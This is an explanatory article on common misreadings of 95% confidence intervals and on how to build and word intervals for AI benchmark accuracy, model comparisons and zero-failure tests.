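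The reverse inference is safer. Greenland and colleagues note that if two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level under the same assumptions. Lytsy and colleagues call this inference a misconception because it isn't always true. It is true for normally distributed estimates with known standard errors, because the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two standard errors.

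**Values inside the interval.** The data support values near the middle of an interval more than values near its ends. In a 2010 study cited by Hoekstra and colleagues, a third of students mistakenly thought that the data support all the values equally. An estimate of 0.25 is 6.8 times as probable if the true mean is 0.25 as it is if the true mean is at either end of the interval, 0.1 or 0.4. Support also doesn't change sharply at the ends. A test of the hypothesis that the true mean is 0.11, just inside the interval, gives a p-value of 0.07, while a test of 0.09, just outside it, gives 0.04.

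Some values inside a confidence interval can be absurd. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, describe 50 observations with an average of 101.71 and a standard deviation of 9.07. A one-sided 95% interval for the true mean runs from 99.56 to infinity. It includes 150, nearly 38 standard errors above the average, because it was designed to rule out only values that are too low.

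A narrow interval isn't necessarily more accurate than a wide one. Morey and colleagues imagine a professor and a PhD student who randomly split data from 50 people in half and analyse one half each. The student's interval is 52 ± 2 and the professor's is 53 ± 4. The student wants to give her estimate more weight because her interval is half as wide. But both estimates come from 25 people in the same experiment, so the average for all 50 weights them equally and is 52.5. Weighting them by the precision inferred from their interval widths would instead give 52.2.

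Her interval is narrower because the people in her half happened to have more similar scores. A difference this large would be rare, since with normal data the wider interval would be less than about 1.5 times as wide as the narrower one in 95% of such splits. Greenland and colleagues do treat width as a direct measure of precision when the statistical model is correct, and this works well when the standard error is known or the sample is large. Even then, a narrow interval can be centered on the wrong value if the measurements are biased.

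### Is the scoring fair?

Surveys differ on which answers are correct. In a Greek survey of medical residents described by Lytsy and colleagues, the answer scored as best was that the true relative risk had a 95% likelihood of falling inside the computed interval. The same answer counted as a mistake in the Dutch survey.

Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, object that some of the Dutch statements are correct under other common meanings of "probability". They suggest that "95% confident" can be short for saying that a statement was drawn at random from a population of statements of which 95% are true, and that we have no other basis for judging it. They also propose expanding statement 4 to say that if this sample is one of the 95% whose average is close enough to the true mean, then the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4.

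Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) reply in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* that the longer version is true but just repeats the definition of a confidence procedure, because "close enough" can only mean that the interval contains the true mean.

They also argue that the problem doesn't depend on the word "probability". They replace it with a made-up word, calling every interval from a 95% procedure "95% bunky". Suppose Bumbledorf's interval is a Student's t interval from ten people, with a sample standard deviation of 0.21. The professor then learns that the population's standard deviation is 0.15. Among samples that overestimate the spread this much, 99.8% of t intervals contain the true mean, so the same interval is now both 95% and 99.8% bunky, whatever the word means. This is the reference class problem again. Someone with reasons for choosing a particular reference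 class could still accept statement 4 without misunderstanding confidence intervals.

The pattern of answers is better evidence that respondents were confused. Under either Miller and Ulrich's interpretation or a flat prior, statements 1 to 5 would be true and statement 6 false. Morey and colleagues analysed answers from 151 master's students and researchers, and only seven gave this pattern. About two would be expected to if everyone had tossed a coin for each statement. Statement 4 also implies statement 1, because every value between 0.1 and 0.4 is above 0, yet only 51% of those who accepted statement 4 accepted statement 1. Accepting statement 4 but not statement 1 is inconsistent under any meaning of "probability", as long as the meaning is the same in both.

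García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana criticise the design of the survey. When every statement is false and respondents have to answer all of them, ignorance looks the same as a wrong belief. They also argue that statement 3 is true for a reason unrelated to the interval, since a true mean is almost never exactly 0. They gave the questionnaire to 313 first-year and 158 master's students in Madrid, with two extra statements that they considered correct:

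- The claim that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 "is true with probability 0.95".
- The data "are compatible with the notion" that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4.

They defend the first of these by comparing a computed interval to a scratch card that nobody can scratch. The card either wins or doesn't, but its owner can still use the probability of having bought a winning one. Lytsy and colleagues reject this statement because it assigns a probability to a fixed parameter after the data are in. The statement is also hard to distinguish from statement 4, which García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana themselves say can be read the same way.

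The first-year students accepted both kinds of statement at about the same rate, roughly 65%, as we would expect from people who had never heard of confidence intervals. The master's students were somewhat more inclined to accept the two extra statements. Afterwards, the researchers asked them which questions they would rather have skipped, and of the 144 who replied, 18 chose all eight and 15 chose none. When the researchers removed the answers to those questions, acceptance rose for both kinds of statement, with no noticeable difference between them.

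García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana conclude that knowledgeable students found a correct way to read the supposedly false statements. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Improving the interpretation of confidence and credible intervals*, see the same results as further evidence of widespread misunderstanding. The data fit both explanations, because both predict that students will accept the two kinds of statement about equally often. But many students wanted to skip questions, which suggests that ignorance is a large part of the problem.

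Statement 5, "95% confident", is the hardest to count as an error because many students learn it from their textbooks. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers examined 23 introductory statistics books and found that 14 gave a computed interval a 95% probability or told readers to be 95% confident in it. Only four gave a definition the researchers considered correct.

In a well-known textbook, David Freedman, Robert Pisani and Roger Purves tell students that they can be "about 95% confident" that a computed interval contains the population percentage, and that the word "confidence" is a reminder that the chances are in the sampling procedure. A reader quoted this book to the statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals*, and argued that statement 5 is therefore correct. Gelman replied that the phrase doesn't work in general, because some 95% procedures occasionally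 give an empty interval, and nobody can be 95% confident that it contains the parameter. But he accepted the phrase for many simple problems. The second edition of Morris DeGroot's textbook used similar wording. According to Morey and colleagues, the fourth edition dropped it and explains why it isn't safe in general.

Scoring statement 4 as an error is also disputed, because Pawitan and colleagues, Lee, and others defend such readings under some conditions. Another critique, Replication Index's *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation* (2018), calls Morey and his co-authors "psycho-Baysians" who want psychologists to change how they analyse data, and questions how likely they are to have found a fundamental flaw after 80 years.

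The survey's instructions partly protect it from this criticism. Respondents had to say whether each statement followed logically from the professor's result, and statements 1, 2 and 4 need a further assumption, either a prior or a choice of reference class. The scoring is harder to defend for statement 3, because "likely" is vague, and for statement 5, which is correct for anyone who learned the textbook's definition of "confident".

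All sides agree that Statement 6 is wrong, but 58% of the researchers accepted it. Even this figure may overstate the misunderstanding, because someone reading quickly could easily mistake the statement for the correct definition, which uses almost the same words: if we repeated the experiment, 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

### What harm does the misreading do?

Reading a 95% confidence interval as a 95% probability that the true value lies inside it often makes very little difference, because with a large sample, such as a big opinion poll, the posterior probability that the interval contains the true value is usually close to 95%.

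The numbers can differ greatly when the data are noisy and large effects are unlikely. Gelman (2017) mentions an estimate that a programme for young children raised their adult earnings by 42%, with a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 82%. He considers a flat prior senseless in such cases. An alternative prior for the effects of such programmes is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table compares the conclusions from the two priors.

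| Claim about the effect on earnings | Flat prior | Prior with standard deviation of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2% and 82% | 95% | 75% |
| Above 20% | 86% | 9% |

The probability that the effect lies within the interval falls by 20 percentage points, but the probability that it exceeds 20% falls by 77 percentage points. A government that would fund the programme only for an effect that large could make an expensive mistake by treating the confidence interval as a posterior.

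Another mistake is to expect 95% of future estimates to fall inside a given 95% interval. When two studies are the same size and unbiased, the second estimate falls outside the first study's interval 17% of the time, more than three times the 5% that this reading implies. A reader who makes this mistake could easily take an ordinary difference between two studies as a sign that something was wrong with one of them.

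Hoekstra and colleagues also blame misunderstandings for some bad research practices, such as checking the data repeatedly or reporting many intervals without correcting for their number. This is plausible, because researchers who see the 95% as a property of each interval have no obvious reason to correct. But the surveys didn't measure whether people who gave wrong answers did worse research, and Hoekstra and colleagues acknowledge that the full impact is unknown.

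Confidence intervals may still lead to fewer mistakes than significance tests. Lytsy and colleagues describe research with Australian students in which 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. In another study, published researchers saw confidence intervals from two studies with similar results. Of those who didn't mention significance, 94.7% correctly judged the results to be similar, compared with 40% of those who did. These participants chose whether to mention significance, so the gap may partly reflect who already understood intervals better.

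### Would another name help?

Some statisticians want to replace the word "confidence" because its everyday meaning can lead people to assign a probability to the computed interval. One proposed replacement is "compatibility interval", which Lytsy and colleagues explain as the range of values compatible with the data under the assumed statistical model. The term doesn't refer to belief or probability, and it fits how many intervals are built, as the set of values that a significance test would not reject.

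Gelman (2016) prefers "uncertainty interval" to "confidence interval", because people use these intervals to convey uncertainty. He concedes that a frequentist interval need not represent uncertainty in the ordinary sense, but says it need not represent confidence either. He also mentions "frequentist coverage interval", which avoids both words. One of his readers would reserve "uncertainty interval" for Bayesian intervals. Lytsy and colleagues report another objection to "uncertainty interval", that it may hide sources of error the interval doesn't account for, such as bias.

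There is little evidence on whether new names would help. Lytsy and colleagues list no study that showed people the same interval under different names. The closest thing to a test is how students responded to the Madrid statement that the data are "compatible" with a true mean between 0.1 and 0.4. Neither group accepted it noticeably more often than the supposedly false statements. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana admit that its wording is vague and has no link to the 95%. A better test would randomly assign people to see one name or another, then ask them to predict, for example, how often a second study's estimate will fall inside the interval.

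Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers are more hopeful about teaching. They suggest presenting confidence intervals and credible intervals side by side, and showing students many intervals from the same procedure so they can see that the 95% is the share of intervals that contain the true value. The guidelines in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) also define a 95% confidence interval by what would happen over many repeated experiments. But their example write-up gives results in the usual form, such as "95% CI [0.39, 0.97]", so readers have to remember the definition.

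## What does a 95% interval on an AI model's accuracy refer to?

Applying the definition of a confidence interval to an AI benchmark requires knowing what a repetition would involve. A psychologist repeating an experiment would recruit new people, but an evaluator repeating a test of a language model could ask the same questions again or draw new ones. These two kinds of repetition lead to different intervals for different quantities. Many papers give no interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

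### The same questions or new ones

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Let x be its chance of answering a given question correctly. If a repetition means asking the same questions again, the parameter is what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, the average of x over the questions in the test. If a repetition means drawing new questions, the parameter is underlying accuracy (NIST's generalized accuracy), the average of x over the whole population of questions. NIST notes that evaluators who report an average score may not make clear which one they are estimating.

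Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the population view for language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population", so that the score measures a skill and not just performance on those questions. With n independent questions and one answer to each, the variance of the score has two parts:

variance = Var(x)/n + (average of x(1 − x))/n

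A model's measured accuracy varies with the choice of questions and with the randomness of its answers. Both affect the result when new questions are drawn, but only the randomness of the answers does when the same questions are asked again.

When answers are either right or wrong, the two parts always add up to θ(1 − θ)/n, where θ is the underlying accuracy. (Var(x) is the average of x² minus θ², and the average of x(1 − x) is θ minus the average of x², so the x² terms cancel.) The sum is the binomial variance, so the earlier intervals for 18 right answers out of 20 don't require all questions to be equally hard.

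A model's benchmark score can vary because the questions change or because its answers to the same questions change, and it matters how much of the variance comes from each. Take two hypothetical models with an underlying accuracy of 90%. The first always gives the same answer to the same question and is right on 90% of the question population. The second has a 90% chance of being right on every question. On fresh sets of 20 questions, both models' scores vary with a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. When the same 20 questions are reused, the second model's scores vary just as much, but the first model's score never changes.

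If the first model gets 18 of the 20 right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, with nothing left to estimate. The Wilson interval from 70% to 97% then applies only to its underlying accuracy. After a perfect score, the textbook interval is the single point 100%, which is exactly right for the model's benchmark accuracy but a poor estimate for the population.

A language model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses its words. Setting the temperature to zero can often make the model deterministic, as Dobriban (2025) points out in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*. Miller advises against doing this just to get a less noisy score. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance x of being right on a true-or-false question is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so x becomes 1 for half the questions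 and 0 for the other half. The answers are no longer random, but Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and asking each question more times can't reduce it.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the parameter being estimated. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, its underlying accuracy is 67% at its normal temperature and 75% at temperature zero.

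### More answers to each question

Evaluators can ask each question several times and average the results. Averaging K answers per question divides the variance from the randomness of the answers by K, but doesn't change the variance from the choice of questions. The table gives the distance in percentage points from the score to either end of a 95% interval for a test of 100 questions, again with chances spread evenly from 0 to 1.

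| Answers per question | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for underlying accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 8.0 | ± 9.8 |
| 2 | ± 5.7 | ± 8.0 |
| 10 | ± 2.5 | ± 6.2 |
| 100 | ± 0.8 | ± 5.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ± 5.7 |

Collecting more answers to each question can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as desired, but only adding questions can bring the last column below 5.7. For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, Miller recommends using the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. This removes the randomness of the answers in one step and gives the figures in the last row.

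If an evaluator asks each question ten times and treats the results as 1,000 independent answers, the interval will be ± 3.1 points. This is wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy but far too narrow for underlying accuracy, which it would contain only about 67% of the time.

The same mistake is possible when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Repeating the test then means drawing new passages, each with its own questions. Using results from Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when allowing for the groups and 0.44 when ignoring them. If 1.34 is right, a nominal 95% interval that ignores the groups contains the underlying score only about 48% of the time. The threefold difference in standard errors comes from asking different questions about the same passage, although Chandrahas (2026), in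 *evalci*, attributes it to asking the same question repeatedly.

NIST illustrates the distinction with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The usual interval, based on the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST also fits statistical models that estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. This approach gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but needs more assumptions.

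The same analysis separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. On two sets of tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, the models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, they tended to answer each question consistently but did much better on some questions than others. When they judged whether arguments were logically valid, their answers to the same question varied more, and their accuracy differed less between questions. With one answer per question and equally long tests, an 83% score gives the same interval for underlying accuracy on both. Collecting several answers to each question would narrow the interval more for the logic questions.

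### Which population?

Benchmark questions are rarely a random sample. People write or select them, much as the Italian statisticians whom Neyman criticised hand-picked their 29 districts. NIST describes the population as the wider set of questions similar to those in the benchmark, and Miller calls it hypothetical. Dobriban defines accuracy as an average over a distribution of questions, which someone has to specify. That is hard for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a popular test of mathematical reasoning, because a committee chooses its six new problems each year.

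A company that wants to use a model to answer its customers' questions therefore can't assume that the 95% applies to those questions. The interval accounts for random variation in which questions are drawn from a population that resembles the benchmark, but not for any difference between that population and the questions the company's customers ask.

Sometimes the population does exist, as when an evaluator saves money by testing a model on 200 questions drawn at random from a benchmark of 10,000. The parameter is then the model's score on all 10,000. Even a deterministic model's score has sampling error here, because another random draw would have picked different questions.

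### Eighty thousand simulated tests

Sample size is becoming more of a problem because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark written with more than 60 mathematicians. It has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. To find out which intervals can be trusted with so little data, they simulated tests of models whose underlying accuracy they knew:

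1. They drew 100 underlying accuracies from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
2. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 tests with 3 questions, 200 with 10, 200 with 30 and 200 with 100. This made 80,000 tests in all.
3. They calculated intervals for every test by several procedures, at nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%.
4. They counted how often the intervals contained the accuracy that had produced the data.

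They repeated the whole experiment five times with different random numbers, and the coverage hardly changed.

The textbook 95% interval, which most evaluators who report intervals use, contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time on 100-question tests and less often on shorter ones. Perfect scores and scores of zero explain much of the shortfall. When true accuracies are uniformly distributed, all 101 possible scores on a 100-question test are equally likely, so about 2% of tests give a perfect score or a zero, and in those cases the interval always misses the true accuracy.

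The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also had low coverage. It too gives a zero-width interval for a perfect score, since every resample of 100 right answers is another perfect score. Wilson's interval and the credible interval with a uniform prior had coverage close to the nominal level at every test length.

A second experiment used grouped questions, with a separate accuracy for each group. Only a Bayesian interval based on a model of the groups had the right coverage at all sample sizes. Standard errors adjusted for the groups, as Miller recommends, did not work well on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available frequentist alternative for such data.

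### A yardstick that matches the prior

Bowyer and colleagues define both meanings of 95% correctly and explain that they judge both kinds of interval by coverage. But they average coverage over accuracies drawn from a uniform distribution, the same distribution they use as the prior for their credible interval. By the averaging identity, the credible interval's average coverage must therefore be 95% at every test length. The simulation could reveal a programming error, but it couldn't show that the interval works when accuracies follow another distribution.

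For the other procedures, the result is real evidence, and the identity makes it possible to check it by hand for a test of three questions. The four possible scores are equally likely under the uniform prior, so average coverage is the average posterior probability of the four intervals. After a score of 0 or 3, the textbook interval is a single point with a posterior probability of zero. After a score of 1 or 2, it has a posterior probability of 99.1%. The average is

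(0 + 0.991 + 0.991 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.50

In the same calculation, Wilson's interval averages 95.6% and the Clopper-Pearson interval averages 99.5%. Wilson's method doesn't use a uniform prior, so its good result wasn't guaranteed.

In the paper's appendix, Bowyer and colleagues tested the credible interval on accuracies that didn't match its prior. They kept the uniform prior but drew the true accuracies from narrower distributions, centred on 50%, 83% and 17%. The credible intervals were too wide, so their coverage was above the nominal level, but the excess disappeared fairly quickly as the tests got longer. This failure is mild, because an interval is only more cautious than it needs to be if its prior allows for accuracies from 0 to 100% when nearly all of them lie between 76% and 90%.

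They also fixed the accuracy at 50%, 80% and 95% and simulated 3,000 tests for each, which is closer to the frequentist definition of coverage. They report much the same behaviour as before. The next table gives the exact coverage for a ten-question test at these three accuracies and a fourth they didn't try.

| Underlying accuracy | Textbook | Wilson | Credible, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
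| 50% | 89.1% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| 80% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 95% | 40.0% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |

The argument against using the textbook interval on short tests therefore applies whatever the model's accuracy, and Wilson's interval performs well throughout. The credible interval performs equally well for accuracies up to 95%, the highest in the appendix, but it fails for near-perfect models, as it did on the 20-question test.

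The appendix is a weaker test for grouped questions because, even with the accuracy fixed, Bowyer and colleagues drew the amount of variation between groups from the same distribution that their Bayesian model assumes. The experiments therefore don't show how the interval would perform if real groups varied much more or much less than the Bayesian model assumes.

Bowyer and colleagues say that the best coverage for a given width requires knowing the true distribution of accuracies, which is usually unavailable. Dobriban, summarizing their work, similarly says that the credible intervals have adequate coverage when one can specify appropriate priors.

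### Twelve chosen pass rates

Arawjo's paper introduces evalstats, a Python tool that automatically chooses statistical methods for small AI tests. To select its defaults, Arawjo simulated tests of up to 100 questions at twelve underlying accuracies between 2% and 98%, running 2,000 for each combination of accuracy and test length. Arawjo also ran a check on real results, drawing random subsets from larger benchmarks and treating the full benchmark score as the truth. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for right-or-wrong answers.

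| Procedure | Average, simulated | Worst case, simulated | Average, real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 82.6% | 16.6% | 90.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Credible, Jeffreys' prior | 95.6% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Another Bayesian interval | 94.9% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The ranking agrees with Bowyer and colleagues' results, but each procedure's average coverage depends on which accuracies are simulated. On tests of 100 questions, the textbook procedure averages 91.3% coverage here and 92.5% in the other simulation. Seven of Arawjo's twelve accuracies are within ten percentage points of 0 or 100%, where this procedure performs worst, compared with a fifth of the accuracies in a uniform distribution.

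The worst cases are more informative than the averages because they don't depend on how common each accuracy is. Several of them can be explained by considering a model with 98% accuracy on a ten-question test. The model gets a perfect score 82% of the time, and the textbook interval then excludes the true accuracy. If it gets nine right, the credible interval with a uniform prior ends at 97.7%, just below the true accuracy. That interval therefore contains the true accuracy only after a perfect score, so its coverage is 82%, close to the 81% in the last row. Wilson's interval contains the true accuracy after either score, since it ends at 98.2% for nine right answers.

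Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval for right-or-wrong answers. The Bayesian interval with Jeffreys' prior did slightly better on a score that combines width and misses, but Arawjo preferred a frequentist method for consistency.

### Priors fitted to public results

The uniform prior is a convention, but enough benchmark results have now been published to estimate how accurate AI systems tend to be. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did part of this for a competition in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*. Their program has to predict an AI system's success rate on a new benchmark from at most 31 of its results there.

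They fitted the prior's mean, m, to 11,251 combinations of system and benchmark with 17.7 million responses in total. Each benchmark counted equally, however many systems had taken it. They set the prior's weight at two imaginary answers, so it is Beta(2m, 2(1 − m)), and the posterior mean after s successes in n attempts is

(2m + s) / (2 + n)

The program uses a separate m for each of 301 systems with enough public results, and an overall average of 0.507 for the rest. That average gives a prior of Beta(1.01, 0.99), which is almost identical to the uniform prior even though it is based on millions of responses. For 18 right answers out of 20, the posterior mean is 0.86 under either prior. For a system with an m of 0.8, the same score would give a posterior mean of 0.89.

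Ergun and colleagues tested the method on 79 other combinations of system and benchmark, leaving out related benchmarks when they fitted the prior. They averaged the predictions' Brier scores (lower is better) at several points between 0 and 31 results. The fitted means scored 0.2003 and a mean of 0.5 for every system scored 0.1996, so the public results did not improve the predictions on average. Raising the prior's weight from 2 imaginary answers to 32 worsened the score to 0.229.

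Only the prior's mean comes from the public data. The weight determines how widely the prior spreads accuracies around that mean, and Ergun and colleagues chose it from a few candidates. The 95% in an interval from their posterior therefore isn't yet a frequency among real systems. They didn't evaluate the coverage of such intervals, and they warn that a narrow interval is not a guarantee.

It is possible to fit the spread as well. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, do this for the questions that a single system answers. Each question has its own chance of success θ, and they look for the distribution p(θ) that makes the observed counts most probable:

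P(y successes in m attempts) = ∫ P(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here m is the number of attempts at a question. The same calculation, applied to systems instead of questions, would separate true differences in accuracy from the random variation in each system's score.

Suppose this showed that the underlying accuracies of comparable systems average 80% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A Beta(12, 3) prior has that mean and standard deviation. After 18 right answers out of 20, the posterior is Beta(30, 5), with a 95% credible interval from 0.73 to 0.95. If 1,000 such systems took tests like this one, about 149 would score 18. About 142 of those would have an accuracy in that range, so the 95% is now a frequency among real systems.

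The reference class problem remains, though. A newly released model is often better than most of those with published results, so the fitted prior could pull its estimate too low. The evaluator would have to choose a narrower group of comparable models, such as recent ones of a similar size, and would then have fewer results for estimating the spread.

### Wording in recent papers

In the surveys, many researchers said that a computed confidence interval had a 95% probability of containing the true value. Recent AI papers contain some subtler errors, including errors by researchers who define the terms correctly.

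Bowyer and colleagues write, below a chart of intervals from a 20-question test of real models, that their recommended methods "yield valid and well-calibrated intervals". Calibration is a long-run property of a procedure, and the chart can't show whether these particular intervals contain the models' true accuracies, because nobody knows those accuracies. A more accurate caption would be: "These intervals stay between 0 and 100%, and in our simulations the procedures behind them had coverage close to their nominal level."

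Chandrahas presents a tool that tests the differences between models on a leaderboard, and promises that one command "will show how many of its rank differences are noise". The tool counts the differences that aren't statistically significant. Calling them noise suggests that the models are probably equally good, which is a claim about the parameter that the test doesn't support. It would be more accurate to say that the command shows how many differences are too small for the data to rule out chance.

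Tironi and colleagues calculate intervals for a population of problems but check them against values for only the problems they tested. They use five attempts at each of 30 mathematics problems to predict results over many more attempts, such as the chance of succeeding 60 times in a row. They then compare the intervals with reference values from 80 attempts at the same problems, and report that "all Mixture intervals cover the reference". The intervals are 25 to 30 percentage points wide, partly because they allow for the choice of problems. The reference values involve no new problems, so intervals that work properly should contain them more than 95% of the time, which makes the result weak evidence that the coverage is right. A clearer version of the claim would be: "All our intervals for the population of problems contain the values from 80 attempts at these 30 problems."

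Arawjo calls Bayesian intervals "confidence intervals" too, "for simplicity", while acknowledging that they are technically credible intervals. By default, evalstats uses Wilson's interval for a single right-or-wrong score and a Bayesian interval for the average difference between two sets of ratings from 1 to 5, and it calls both 95% confidence intervals. For the ratings, a user could write: "95% credible interval under the tool's default prior. In simulations, the procedure's coverage averaged 95.2% and was 87.3% in the worst case."

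## What does 95% mean when two models are compared or no failures are seen?

Evaluators usually want to know more than a model's accuracy, such as which of two models is better or whether a model ever does something dangerous. Readers of such results easily treat the 95% as a yes-or-no answer, which can make the frequentist and Bayesian interpretations seem to contradict each other.

### Models with 85 and 78 right answers

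Suppose model A answers 85 of 100 questions correctly, and model B answers 78 of a separate 100 from the same population. A leads by 0.07, and the standard error of the difference combines the errors of both scores:

√( 0.85 × 0.15/100 + 0.78 × 0.22/100 ) = 0.055

The textbook 95% confidence interval for the difference in underlying accuracy is 0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.055, or −0.04 to 0.18. This interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. The one-sided p-value is 0.10, so a flat prior on the difference gives a 90% probability that A is better.

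A sceptic who expects the two models to be closely matched might use the prior N(0, 0.03²), which puts 95% of its probability on differences of less than six percentage points in either direction. With this prior, the posterior mean of A's lead falls from 7 points to 1.6, and the probability that A is better falls to 73%.

| Figure | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval, −0.04 to 0.18 | The procedure behind this interval captures the true difference in about 95% of repeated tests |
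| One-sided p-value, 0.10 | If A and B were equally accurate, A would lead by 7 points or more in about 10% of such tests |
| Probability of 0.90 | Given these scores and a flat prior, A is 90% likely to be more accurate |
| Probability of 0.73 | Given these scores and the sceptical prior, A is 73% likely to be more accurate |

A difference can be "not significant" even when model A is 90% likely to be better. Under the flat prior, the difference becomes significant in A's favour only when the probability that A is better reaches 97.5%. Any probability between 2.5% and 97.5% counts as "not significant", so a non-significant result doesn't mean that the models are probably equal.

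Someone who has to pick one of two equally cheap models should pick A under either prior. If B is already in use and switching is worthwhile only for a gain of more than two points, the prior matters more. The probability of such a gain is 82% under the flat prior and 44% under the sceptical one. (All these figures assume that nobody picked A because it came top of a longer list.)

Bowyer and colleagues calculate the probability of superiority by giving each accuracy its own uniform prior. They draw 2,000 values from each posterior, here Beta(86, 16) for A and Beta(79, 23) for B, and count how often A's value is higher. This also gives about 90%. They point out that frequentists can't assign a probability to one model being better than the other.

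Together, the two uniform priors imply that the models will be 33 points apart on average, so they are less neutral than they may look. A gap that large is a strange thing to expect between two versions of the same model, which is a good reason to consider the sceptical prior.

Bowyer and colleagues also mention a 1969 result by Altham that links Fisher's exact test, a standard frequentist test, to a more cautious prior. For these scores, the test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.14. A Bayesian gets the same number as the probability that B is better by starting with only one imaginary wrong answer for A and one imaginary right answer for B.

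### When both models answer the same questions

Evaluators can usually give both models the same 100 questions. If A and B find the same questions hard, much of the luck in the choice of questions affects both scores equally and cancels out of the difference. What matters is then how often the models disagree. If only A is right on b questions and only B is right on c, the standard error of the difference is

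√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

The scores of 85 and 78 fix b − c at 7, but b + c can vary.

| Only A right | Only B right | 95% confidence interval | Probability that A is better, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 12 | −0.04 to 0.18 | 90% |
| 12 | 5 | −0.01 to 0.15 | 96% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.01 to 0.13 | 99% |

The top row is close to what two unrelated models would produce, so pairing gains nothing there. In the bottom row, the models disagree on only nine questions, and A wins eight of them. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either model, and A would win eight or more only 2% of the time. The same two scores can therefore differ significantly or not, and readers can't tell which from a leaderboard that publishes only totals.

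Two models often disagree on only a few questions, which makes large-sample formulas unreliable. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with few questions and found that the frequentist intervals they tried for paired data had coverage well below the nominal level. They recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two models' answers.

### Waiting until the intervals separate

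A popular shortcut is to compute a 95% interval for each model and declare a winner only if the two intervals don't overlap. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) recommend this rule for credible intervals and call it simple and transparent.

It is much stricter than a 5% test. Suppose two independent estimates each have a standard error of s. Their intervals separate when the estimates are more than 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s apart. The standard error of the difference is only √2 × s = 1.41s, so the rule requires a difference of

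3.92 / 1.41 = 2.77 standard errors

If two models were equally good, their 95% intervals would fail to overlap 0.6% of the time. A rule that declares a difference only when the intervals don't overlap therefore has less power than a 5% test. If the 5% test would detect a true difference 80% of the time, the overlap rule would detect it only 51% of the time. To make the rule equivalent to a 5% test, the evaluator would have to draw 83% intervals.

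For A and B on separate questions, the rule raises the lead needed from about 11 points to about 15. It can be even stricter on shared questions because it ignores the pairing. When A wins eight of nine disagreements, a 15-point lead is over five standard errors of the paired difference. The rule's strictness also depends on how the two models' standard errors compare, and it approaches an ordinary 5% test when one is far larger than the other.

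In their own rankings, Hariri and colleagues use a less strict rule than non-overlapping intervals. They divide the difference between two models' posterior means by its standard error and rank one model above the other when the result exceeds 1.645. This threshold corresponds to a 95% posterior probability that the ranking is correct, or a two-sided test at the 10% level. Requiring the intervals not to overlap would raise the required posterior probability to 99.7%.

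In their simulation, two artificial models have average accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% on a set of 30 questions. With 80 answers to each question, the ranking is correct 83.7% of the time. It takes about 199 answers per question to reach the 1.645 threshold, and by the same arithmetic it would take about 565 for the intervals to stop overlapping.

An interval for the difference itself answers the question directly and can take account of pairing.

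### One hundred trials without a failure

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 opportunities to misbehave and it never does. The textbook and bootstrap intervals again shrink to a single point, here zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that such an interval is correct only if the true rate is zero.

The Clopper-Pearson method gives a more useful answer. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate U at which 100 clean trials would have a probability of just 5%:

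(1 − U)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

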